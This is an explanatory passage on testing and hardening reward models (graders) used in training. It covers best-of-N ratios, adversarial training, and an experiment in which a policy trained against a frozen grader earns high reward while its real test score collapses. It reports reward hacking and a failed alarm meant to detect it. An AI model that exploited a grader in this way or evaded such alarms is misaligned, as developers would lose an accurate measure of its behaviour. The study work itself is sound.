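Before starting another training run, a developer can test a grader under mild pressure by having it choose among sampled answers. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) sample N answers, let the grader choose one, and divide the average quality of its choices by the average quality of the best available answers. A perfect grader scores 1 at any N. They tested two language models that judged Python programs without running them. The weaker judge's ratio fell from 0.835 with two programs to 0.729 with 32, while the stronger judge's fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be chance. A steep fall suggests that a policy could exploit the grader.

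Training a grader on adversarial examples can make it more robust. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026) altered answers with random edits, score-raising word swaps and unrelated sentences, and penalised the grader whenever it scored the altered version above the original. They also trained it on slightly perturbed word vectors. The success rate of random-edit attacks then fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, but a kind of word swap that wasn't used in training still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

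They then froze these reward models and used them to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. With the weaker KL penalty, it won 46.3% of comparisons against a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, and the policies also stayed closer to their starting point. But the gains are small, and the judge was another language model. The reward models had also trained against edited text rather than a policy, so the results don't show whether co-training produces a reusable grader.

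Accuracy on standard benchmarks wouldn't have shown which reward model was more robust. Adversarial training changed average accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.9% in the 3-billion-parameter version that Tamber and colleagues attacked.

Reddy and Karmakar compared a frozen grader with graders that kept learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 400 steps to write short Python programs. The grader was a linear model that scored programs using features of their code. In two runs, they refitted it every 25 steps on 10% of the policy's recent programs, with labels either from running the tests or from a language-model judge.

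| Source of reward | Reward at the end | True test score at the end | Best true score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen grader | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Grader refitted on a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Grader refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results themselves | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The frozen grader gave the highest reward to the worst programs. Refitting it prevented most of the damage, and labels from real tests helped more than labels from a judge. But each row comes from a single run, and such a simple grader is unusually easy to exploit. Even the policy trained directly on test results ended far below its best score, so exploiting the grader doesn't explain the whole decline in the other runs.

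They had also planned to use the grader's average error on newly tested programs as an alarm for reward hacking. It failed, as the error had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the size of the gap between reward and true score. This may be partly because the alarm used absolute errors, which count underrated programs as well as overrated ones. Tracking the average of score minus label measures overrating more directly.

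The frozen grader in this experiment was trained only on programs from the starting model, much like the frozen discriminator in Chi and colleagues' comparison. Neither experiment tested a grader that had been co-trained with one language-model policy and then frozen for use with another. Anil and colleagues came closer in their small image task. They froze a co-trained verifier and trained the prover to fool it, and the verifier held up.

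A developer can test whether the grader can be reused by freezing it, training a fresh policy against it from the reference model, and collecting trusted labels on a sample of the policy's answers. The grader passes if the quality measured by those labels rises with the grader's score and stays high for as long as the planned reuse would last. If quality peaks and then falls, the developer can still use the grader for shorter runs or keep refitting it on new labels.
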